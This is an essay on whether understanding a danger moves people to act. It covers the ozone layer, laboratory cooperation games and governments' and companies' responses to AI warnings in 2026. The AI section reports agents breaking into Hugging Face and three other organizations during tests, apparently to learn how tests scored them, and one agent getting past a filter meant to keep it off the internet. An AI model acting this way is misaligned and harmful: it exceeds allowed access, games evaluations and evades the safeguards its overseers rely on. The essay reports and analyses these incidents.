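Ozone depletion was a real danger that people averted by acting, not by luck. The chemistry is well understood. Ozone-depleting gases in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to their levels before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Governments also exceeded their original 1987 goal of halving CFC use.

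Even so, this history suggests that people do not always act once they understand a danger. Newspaper readers knew of the threat to the ozone layer by the mid-1970s, but most governments did almost nothing about it for another decade. They could have banned CFCs in spray cans at once, as the United States did, but they waited until they expected to lose little by acting.

The ozone case gives more support to the claim that knowing the stakes is enough when a remedy is affordable, and to a stronger version of it than the American figures suggest. Giving up CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone, so its decision shows little more than that countries do what benefits them. For India and China, it was not worthwhile until others paid. The remedy was affordable for the world as a whole, and governments found a way to share the cost. The remedy also depended partly on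 governments, because companies worked hardest on substitutes when they expected restrictions on CFCs.

The response to ozone depletion is also strong evidence for latent collective control. Nearly every government agreed to change what factories made, and the chemistry of the upper atmosphere changed as a result. But this meant replacing one family of chemicals, a much smaller task than replacing fossil fuels.

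## Laboratory tests of cooperation against a known shared loss

Ozone depletion differed from climate change in its cost, in the number of industries involved and in how much the leading country stood to gain. History alone can't show which difference mattered most, but in a laboratory game researchers can tell every player exactly what is at stake, pay them real money and change one rule at a time. Groups in these games often fail to prevent a loss that every member knows about and could afford to help prevent. They do better when they know how much effort is enough, when they themselves benefit from that effort, and when a vote binds everyone.

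### Paying to avoid a shared loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, which was to fund a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the account reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all of that money, depending on the group. Everyone knew the target and the risk from the start.

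An equal share of the target was €20 each. The two middle columns show what a player would take home on average.

| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | All pay €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, players were better off keeping their money, so those groups did not really fail. At 50%, keeping and paying were worth the same on average, though a cautious player would have preferred a guaranteed €20. The group was clearly better off paying only at 90%, and half the groups facing that risk still missed the target.

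Those groups narrowly missed the target, which left their members worse off on average than if nobody had paid. If a group stops at €114, each member has paid €19 and has a 10% chance of keeping the other €21, which is worth €2.10 on average. If nobody pays, each member can expect €4.

The 90% game resembles the assurance game between two nuclear rivals. If the other five players pay €100 between them, the sixth does best to pay the last €20. If the others pay nothing, one player can't reach the target alone and would waste money by trying. But players can disagree over who should pay. If five of them paid €24 each, the sixth could keep the full €40, and the five would still have €16 each, far more than they could expect if the group failed. A player may pay little early on and hope the others will make up the difference. If several do so, the group can run out of time, because six players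 can add at most €24 in the final round.

Ten groups per condition is a small sample, so the exact success rates are uncertain, but more groups succeeded when the danger was greater, which fits the mobilization claim. The claim has limits, because only half the groups in the 90% condition succeeded, even though the players knew the stakes and the remedy was worth its cost to each of them if the others paid too.

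Unequal wealth makes it harder to agree on a fair share. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, researchers repeated the 90% game with some groups whose members started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. Poorer players contributed a larger share of their money than richer ones. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports a similar imbalance and adds that the contributions people considered fair would not have added up to the target.

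*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected to happen. The messages encouraged people who were already willing to pay but had no effect on committed free riders.

### Not knowing how much is enough

Milinski's players knew that their group had to contribute €120 to avoid the loss. In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment in which some groups did not know how much they needed to contribute. Cooperation collapsed in those groups, but not in groups that knew the threshold and were unsure only how much they would lose by missing it.

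Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty it takes to cause the collapse. They put 500 students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every contributed chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15.

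The threshold was 150 chips in some groups. In the others it could be anywhere within a stated range centred on 150, and a computer drew the exact number after everyone had contributed. Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

| Threshold | What one more €1 chip saves its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who gave what they had pledged |
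|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15, if it is the 150th | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The second column shows why cooperation collapsed. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95, after subtracting the €0.05 it earns from the €1 price. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of ten chips, each extra chip within the range cuts the chance of disaster by a tenth. That saves the buyer a tenth of €15, or €1.50, so the chip is worth buying. If the range is twenty chips wide, the chip saves only €0.75, less than it costs. The break-even range is 15 ÷ 0.95, or 15.8 chips. As this calculation predicts, cooperation broke down between ranges of ten and twenty.

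Even with the range of twenty, the chip saves the group more than it costs, since ten players saving 75 cents each adds up to €7.50. The wider range therefore turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect. Suppose the players know that the threshold is 150 chips but the loss could be anywhere between €10 and €20. The 150th chip costs a player 95 cents and still saves that player at least €10, so the player buys it whatever the loss turns out to be.

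Real thresholds are rarely known precisely. Barrett and Dannenberg cite evidence that polar ice sheets tipped in the past when CO2 was between 350 and 550 parts per million. Today's concentration, about 425, is within that range. They conclude that when a threshold is this uncertain, fear of crossing it will not keep countries cooperating, and that a treaty needs its own penalties, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

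Better science could narrow the range of possible thresholds. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, researchers gave some groups an early warning of where the threshold was. Players cooperated more when the warning was accurate to within 10%, although some groups still failed. A warning accurate only to within 30% did not help.

Earlier experiments reviewed in the same paper found that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so describing the danger as a line that countries must not cross may have helped climate negotiators. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues instead that climate tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to prompt action. The experiments don't settle this, because they gave players a precise range for the threshold and a loss in euros,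 and nobody can give voters either.

### Benefits that go to someone else

Most of the benefit of cutting emissions will go to people who are not yet born. *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues, 2013) adapted Milinski's game to study this. Each player again received €40, and the group again needed €120. This time the players kept any money they had not paid in, whether or not the group succeeded. Each player also earned a €45 bonus if the group succeeded, with a 90% chance of losing it if the group failed. Some groups would get the bonus the next day, others would get it seven weeks later, and for the rest the organizers would spend it on planting oak trees. *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (Max Planck Society, 2013) gives the results.

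| Form of the bonus | Groups that met the target | Average total paid by a group |
|---|---|---|
| Cash the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| Cash after seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| Oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

The difference between the two cash conditions could easily be due to chance. If the delay had no effect, a gap of three groups or more would still appear in over a third of such comparisons.

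The result for the oak trees is too lopsided to be chance, but replacing the cash bonus with trees changed the players' own payoffs as well as the timing. With a cash bonus, a player who paid €20 in a successful group took home €65, compared with an average of €44.50 if nobody paid. With the trees, a player who paid €20 took home €20, compared with €40 for paying nothing. Contributing to the trees was therefore a gift rather than an investment, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from impatience and how much from reluctance to give money away. The tree groups still gave nearly half of what they needed.

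Jacquet and colleagues concluded that climate negotiations are unlikely to succeed if countries can gain in the short term only by refusing to cooperate. Since then, cheap solar power has given countries some short-term gains from cooperating.

### Leaving something for the next group

*Cooperating with the future* (2014), by Hauser, Rand and colleagues, tested whether people would leave enough of a shared resource for real people who would play later. Five online players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20 to exchange for money. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group of five. If they took more, every later group got nothing. After each group, there was an 80% chance that another would follow. A selfish player should always take 20, because later players can't reward or punish earlier ones.

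Of the 18 pools that went on to a second group, only four still had anything in them, and none survived to the fourth group. Yet 68% of the players had taken no more than their fair share of ten units. Martin Nowak, one of the researchers, explained in Harvard Gazette's *Tomorrow isn’t such a long time* (2014) that typically four players held back and one took the maximum. If four players take ten units each and the fifth takes 20, they remove 60 units, which is enough to destroy the pool.

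In another version, each player voted on how much everyone should take, and all five received the median, the middle of the five votes. All 20 pools survived until the games ended. The researchers chose the median because one extreme vote can't move it far. With an average, a player who expected someone else to vote for 20 would have had to vote for less than they wanted to offset that vote.

A rough calculation shows why voting worked so well. Suppose each player wants either 10 units or 20, and has a 68% chance of wanting 10. All five will want 10 only 15% of the time, but a majority of at least three will 81% of the time. The vote would therefore have saved most pools even if nobody had changed their mind. But people did change their minds, and 88% of the votes were for 10 units or fewer, which raises the chance of such a majority to 99%. Some players had probably been willing to hold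 back all along but feared that others would take advantage of them.

Voting worked only when it bound all five players, because when it bound three, the other two could still empty the pool. In simulations of fifteen successive groups, based on the players' decisions, 84% of pools survived under full voting but only 1.5% under partial voting. The researchers compared partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, which did not bind countries that stayed out. Another team later repeated the study successfully, according to FORRT's *Cooperating with the future*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

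Voting also works when players don't know the exact threshold. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) told some groups that the pool would refill if they took no more than 40 units, and others only that the limit was between 30 and 50. In both cases, groups that voted usually preserved the pool, while groups that did not vote often emptied it.

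The uncertainty itself made little difference. This seems to contradict Barrett and Dannenberg, but their players had a selfish reason to cooperate when the threshold was known, and uncertainty removed that reason. In the game with later groups, a selfish player gains by taking everything even when the threshold is known, so there is no such reason for uncertainty to remove.

A preprint from January 2026 helps explain why the pools run out without a vote. *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future* (Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues, 2026) compared generations of three players with generations of one. In both cases the pool held 60 units and refilled if the generation took no more than 30. Of the first-generation players who decided alone, 98% left enough for the next generation, but only 70% of those in groups of three kept to their share. From these rates, the researchers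 calculated that the pool would last 4.7 of the game's five generations with one player in each, but only 1.7 with three. It lasted somewhat longer in simulations based on the players' actual choices, because some people took much less than their share and made up for others who took more.

Nearly everyone was therefore willing to leave something for future strangers, at least when the sums were small. Many became less willing when they had to rely on others in their own generation. They may have distrusted those others, which would fit the survey finding that people underestimate how many of their compatriots would pay to fight global warming. They may also have felt more responsible when deciding alone, since they would have nobody else to blame if the resource ran out.

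Groups also do better when their members can punish each other. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, found that groups without this option were unlikely to provide enough for later generations. Allowing punishment within a generation was partly successful, whereas the binding vote saved every pool in Hauser's main experiment.

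### From players to states and companies

Comparisons between versions of a game are more useful than the success rates themselves, which do not predict how often governments will succeed. The comparisons are especially useful when simple arithmetic explains the difference. For example, when the range of possible thresholds is wide, each contribution achieves less for the contributor, whether that is a student or a finance ministry.

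The stakes were tiny, €40 in some games and about a dollar in others. Balmford and colleagues cite evidence that people play much the same way for larger sums, but those sums are still far smaller than a national budget. Governments also have expert advisers and months to prepare, so they should make fewer careless mistakes, but they would save far more by free-riding.

Most players were anonymous strangers who met once. Governments deal with each other for decades and can reward or punish each other through trade, which should make cooperation easier than in the laboratory. But the players had an advantage too, because an organizer told them the threshold and the loss, and nobody paid for advertisements disputing either. Most games also gave everyone the same amount of money, whereas rich and poor countries argue at climate conferences about who should pay.

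The games also leave out distributive conflict. In Milinski's game, every member of a group gains if the group meets its target, and no one stands to lose from success as a coal mine owner would from climate policy. Players also decide for themselves, while a government answers to voters and lobbyists. Balmford and colleagues note that cooperation fell in an earlier experiment when elected representatives made the decisions. These experiments can therefore show that free-riding and distrust are enough to cause failure, but not how much they contributed to the actual failure on climate change.

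Hauser and colleagues offered some evidence from outside the laboratory. Among 128 countries, the more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies, even after controlling for income, education and corruption. But the index they used also measures energy security and affordability, which benefit people today, so it is a poor measure of concern for future generations.

The binding vote is the most promising remedy in these experiments, but also the hardest to reproduce among states, because an organizer imposed it on the players and countries have to agree to be bound. Even the Montreal Protocol's majority votes bind only the countries that chose to join.

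Companies are easier to bind, because a national legislature can set one rule for every firm in the country. Without such a rule, a company may lose more by holding back than the players did. A player who paid €20 into the shared account lost only that €20, but a company that holds back can also lose customers to competitors that do not. If some of those competitors are abroad, a national law binds only some of the companies involved, just as the partial vote that failed to save the pools bound only some of the players.

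## How governments and companies have responded to warnings about AI

The people who build the most advanced AI systems know about the danger, and several of them signed a public warning about it in 2023. They kept competing, but in 2026 some slowed down for weeks at a time, and governments began enforcing laws on advanced AI and opened talks about it. Many of the voluntary steps followed incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, broke into outside organizations. Almost none of these measures addresses structural AI risk.

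### How widely people accept the warnings

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, but no leading company stopped. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged in the Bletchley Declaration that the most powerful models could do catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". That phrase fits misuse and accidents better than harm that results from ordinary competition.

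Experts still disagree about how serious the danger is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers misuse, malfunctions and "systemic" risks to employment and human autonomy. The systemic risks come closest to structural risk. According to the report, some economists expect new jobs to replace those lost to AI, while others expect wages and employment to fall sharply. The report describes equally wide disagreement about whether people will lose control of AI systems.

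In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The question combined the two outcomes, so we can't tell how many researchers had a gradual loss in mind. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had AI specialists debate the risks for months with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Afterwards the specialists still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters at 0.38%.

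Members of the public worry more than specialists do, at least in the United States. The Pew Research Center surveyed both groups in 2024.

| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 15% |
| Expect AI to leave fewer jobs in 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Fear that government will regulate too little, rather than too much | 58% | 56% |

The public and the experts differ most on AI in general and on its effect on jobs. That effect is close to a structural risk, and the public worries about it more than the experts do. The two groups agree on regulation.

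### Pauses after the break-ins

Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise in February 2026. Since 2023 it had pledged to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards fell short. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company had decided that it would lose too much by stopping alone, as a household would if it built a levee for everyone by itself.

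In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to find out how the test would score them. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests.

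OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models with outside tools, and would resume training once it was confident in its new safeguards.

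OpenAI may have had enough information to act earlier. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that a *New York Times* investigation found OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI slowed down in response to the incident rather than the warnings.

### Amodei's call to slow down

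On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole AI industry to slow down. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), adapted its title from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by AI company employees in July. He called for the slowdown because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because he feared that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

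He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two, spent on making models safe, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators can check whether each company keeps its promises.
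- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. They would need government support, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not anyone followed, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk of xAI replied that "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump refused. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has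 Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Amodei (2026) gave more detail on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he asked for a law requiring the leading companies to assess the risks of each new model when they start training it, submit it to outside tests and admit permanent evaluators. Regulators could block a model that is too dangerous or whose safeguards have not kept up with its abilities. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable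 model to help build the next one.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of this wait. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Häggström (2026) considered a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He assumed that once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of models would bring AI to the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, far less than the year or two that Amodei thought valuable. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Even these figures are upper limits, because engineers could keep using the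 older models while they wait.

Evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi writes that AI companies have not given evaluators an employee's full access, partly to protect their trade secrets. He also doubts that audits would restrain a company that follows the letter of the rules but ignores their purpose.

Others thought Amodei wanted too much regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, objected that nobody would oversee the officials who held the off switch, and that rules written for the largest companies would protect them from new competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which reports his objection, adds that Google had released four advanced models between mid-October and 18 November. Google evidently kept releasing models after Hassabis gave his support in September,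 though Amodei had not asked anyone to stop.

### Laws in Europe and the American states

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. It can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The makers of the most powerful models must assess "systemic risk", which in practice is a narrower term than structural risk. The EU's code of practice singles out four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

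The EU also postponed the act's stricter rules for companies that supply AI for sensitive decisions, such as hiring, lending and policing. These companies were due to comply that same August, but an amendment in force since 27 July gives them until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into certain products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards were not ready.

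In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, to follow it and to report serious incidents. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This definition excludes structural harm, which does not come from a single incident.

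Congress could still override the states. In 2025, some members tried to block state AI regulation without passing any federal rules to replace it, which Amodei opposed. By contrast, the most drastic proposal in Congress is a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, which would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

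### The White House Accord

President Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check the monitoring, and to put a board committee in charge.

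Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so the companies may choose their own, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

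Trump has remained opposed to slowing AI down. At a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, he admitted that AI has "some bad elements" but rejected any "globalist" regulation, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. After the summit he told a reporter that he and President Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

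### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington on 25 September to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They also agreed to a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

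The presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen, a few hours before their nuclear talks with President Putin. But by early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange promised for November went beyond that conversation.

The one result Bessent named was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but he also said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The second version is much narrower, because it would let a drone choose its own target in a small operation. China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according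 to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement extends one from 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The United States and China meanwhile kept competing. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and China threatened to respond. In September the US defence secretary had announced a new command for autonomous warfare. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

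### What the measures cover

The table lists what prompted each measure, whether it binds anyone and which risks it is meant to reduce.

| Measure | Prompted by | Binding? | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Forecasts | Yes; New York's from 2027 | Misuse, accidents, loss of control |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Forecasts | Yes | Mainly misuse and loss of control |
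| EU rules on sensitive decisions | Forecasts and past cases of unfair treatment | From December 2027 | Unfair or unsafe decisions about individuals |
| Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Incidents | No | Loss of control |
| White House Accord | Incidents | No | Misuse, loss of control |
| US–China incident channel | Both | No known penalty | Accidents, misunderstandings |
| US–China agreement on military AI | Forecasts | No known penalty | Loss of human control in war |
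| Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay | Mainly forecasts | No | Loss of control |

Legislators in the EU and California passed their binding AI rules in response to forecasts of harm, before any AI agent had attacked Hugging Face. But the American laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. They do not let officials stop a dangerous model in advance, which Amodei's proposed law would allow.

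No measure in the table was designed mainly to prevent structural harm. Even if every company complied with every measure, and no model ever helped a criminal, hacked a computer or escaped control, employers could still replace their workers with AI because their competitors had done so. The workers would lose their wages and their power to strike, although nobody had broken a rule or made a mistake.

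Three of the measures come close to addressing structural risk. A waiting period would slow a race that no company can safely leave on its own, and racing is a structural cause of accidents. But Amodei wants it in order to keep control of the models. He lists "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI, yet none of his five principles for a law is about jobs or the influence of ordinary people. The military agreement also counters a competitive pressure, since each army has a reason to let machines decide faster than its rival's soldiers can. The EU's postponed rules will require that a person can oversee and overrule AI in sensitive decisions. This will protect job applicants from unfair rejection by a hiring program, but it won't stop an employer from replacing a whole department with AI.

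### A fast response or a cheap one

These responses came faster than those in the older cases. The White House Accord came 78 days after the Hugging Face attack ended, whereas the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about the ozone layer. Companies also gave up something of value. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

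The comparison is too favorable to AI, because governments at Montreal agreed to halve their use of CFCs, while those who signed the accord agreed to no such cut. The companies can also withdraw nearly all their promises, as Anthropic did in February with a pledge less than three years old. Investors did not seem to think its new measures would cost much. Its shares, which it had begun selling to the public that month, rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, since investors may also reward a company for looking responsible.

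The pauses support the first reading and the accord supports the second. The AI companies may have started with the easiest restraint, as American companies did with CFCs in spray cans. We will know more when a company has to let a competitor take the lead in order to keep a promise.

### The four questions

The leaders of the main AI companies acknowledged the danger of extinction in a public statement in May 2023, and governments acknowledged catastrophic risks in the Bletchley Declaration that November. Neither document set out structural risk as a separate danger, although researchers had described it by 2019. A weak response to structural risk is therefore poorer evidence of whether people act on what they know, because many of those who would have to act have not yet accepted that the danger exists.

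To address misuse and accidents, companies can test models, restrict access to them and delay their release. These steps are a small burden compared with the catastrophes the companies fear, but nobody has shown that they would keep a much more capable system under control. Governments have not agreed on how to remedy the gradual loss of jobs and influence.

Three years is a short time by the standard of climate change, but AI moves faster than the climate does. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points out that in four years, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A law that takes five years to pass and apply might come too late for AI, even though that would be quick for climate policy.

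Governments have set no goal for AI as precise as limiting warming to 1.5°C or cutting deaths from resistant infections by 10%, so nobody can calculate how far they have fallen short. For the pauses, it is clearer what would have happened otherwise, since OpenAI would presumably have kept training in August if its agents had not attacked Hugging Face. Only the company and its evaluators can judge whether pausing for those weeks made its later models safer.

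## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Governments knew about the danger in all four older cases but met their goals only for the ozone layer. Knowledge was not enough, so other conditions must have decided the results. Four cases are too few to show which ones, and critics of the mobilization claim may have chosen the three failures because they failed. But studies of many more environmental treaties support the conclusion that understanding a problem makes success more likely without ensuring it.

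### The four cases side by side

The first row measures time from the year when it becomes fair to expect a response, which for the ozone layer is the year of the first warning.

| | Climate change | Antimicrobial resistance | Nuclear disarmament | Ozone layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since the stakes were known | 34 (from 1992) | 25 (from 2001) | 56 (from 1970) | 52 (from 1974), with a treaty after 13 |
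| Agreement on the remedy | On cutting emissions, but not on ending fossil fuel use | On avoiding misuse, but not on limits for farms | None, since many think the weapons prevent war | Wide from 1987 |
| Substitutes | Cheap for electricity, scarce for steel and aviation | Good for many farm uses, few for treating the sick | None that supporters of deterrence accept | Cheap and soon available |
| Decisive actors | A few large emitters, then most other countries | Millions of doctors, farmers and patients | Nine states, two of which own 86% of the warheads | A few dozen companies |
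| Who pays | Fossil fuel producers and today's consumers | Today's farmers, patients and health services | Each state that disarms | CFC producers and users, with aid for poorer countries |
| Who gains | Mostly people not yet born | Future patients everywhere | Everyone, if disarmament is safe | Everyone, including the countries that led |
| Delay before harm | Decades | Days for a patient, decades for the world | None once a war starts | Decades |
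| Result against goal | 1.5°C missed, 2°C off course | About one plan in ten funded, against a goal of six in ten | No negotiations | Exceeded |
| Result against counterfactual | Emissions 3–10% lower | Unknown | Fewer nuclear states, effect on war disputed | Most of the ozone loss avoided |

The table has exceptions to two common explanations for failure, the large number of actors and the long delay before harm. Nuclear disarmament is stuck even though it depends on only nine states, and countries phased out CFCs even though these chemicals do most of their damage decades after their release.

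The ozone case differs more clearly in its cheap substitutes and in the overlap between those who paid and those who gained. The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use in the 1970s and expected to gain from giving them up. For greenhouse gases, the overlap is poor. Sunstein cites an estimate from 2000 that 2.5°C of warming would cost India 4.9% of its output and Africa 3.9%, but the United States only 0.45% and China 0.22%, while Russia would gain. Economists have since raised their estimates of the damage considerably, but the United States and China, the two largest emitters, made many of their early decisions when figures like these were current.

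### Scoring the results on one scale

The last two rows of the table can point in different directions. Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, describes a way to combine them:

effectiveness = (actual result − result without a treaty) ÷ (best possible result − result without a treaty)

A score of 0 means the treaty changed nothing, and 1 means it achieved everything cooperation could have. For the ozone layer, officials projected a 50% loss by 2100 without controls and 1.2% with the Montreal Protocol. If the best possible result was no loss at all, the treaty scores 48.8 ÷ 50, or 0.98.

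For the climate, we can take 1.5°C of warming as the best possible result and the projection made in 2015, about 4°C, as the result without a treaty. Projected warming has since fallen to 2.8°C, so the score is 1.2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.48. That score credits policy with the entire improvement. If half of it would have happened anyway, the result without a treaty would have been 3.4°C and the score would be 0.6 ÷ 1.9, or 0.32. Young calls the scale attractive but hard to apply, and these examples show why, since the score depends on the result without a treaty, which nobody can observe.

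Nuclear disarmament can't be scored at all, because campaigners would consider a world without nuclear weapons the best outcome, while a firm believer in deterrence might consider it worse than the present one.

### Knowledge helps but is not enough

Governments knew the stakes in every case, so knowledge can't explain why one succeeded and three did not. Knowledge might still have been necessary for the success, but testing that would require cases in which people did not understand the problem, and the table has none.

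Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011), in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, found that a good understanding of the problem was close to necessary for success, but not sufficient. They used two collections of expert ratings, one with 37 cases and one with 172, where each case was a treaty or a part or phase of one, and searched for combinations of conditions that tended to go with success or failure. A good understanding of the problem was part of all but one of the combinations that led to success in the smaller collection, and all of them in the larger one. But many of the combinations that led to failure did not involve much uncertainty about the problem.

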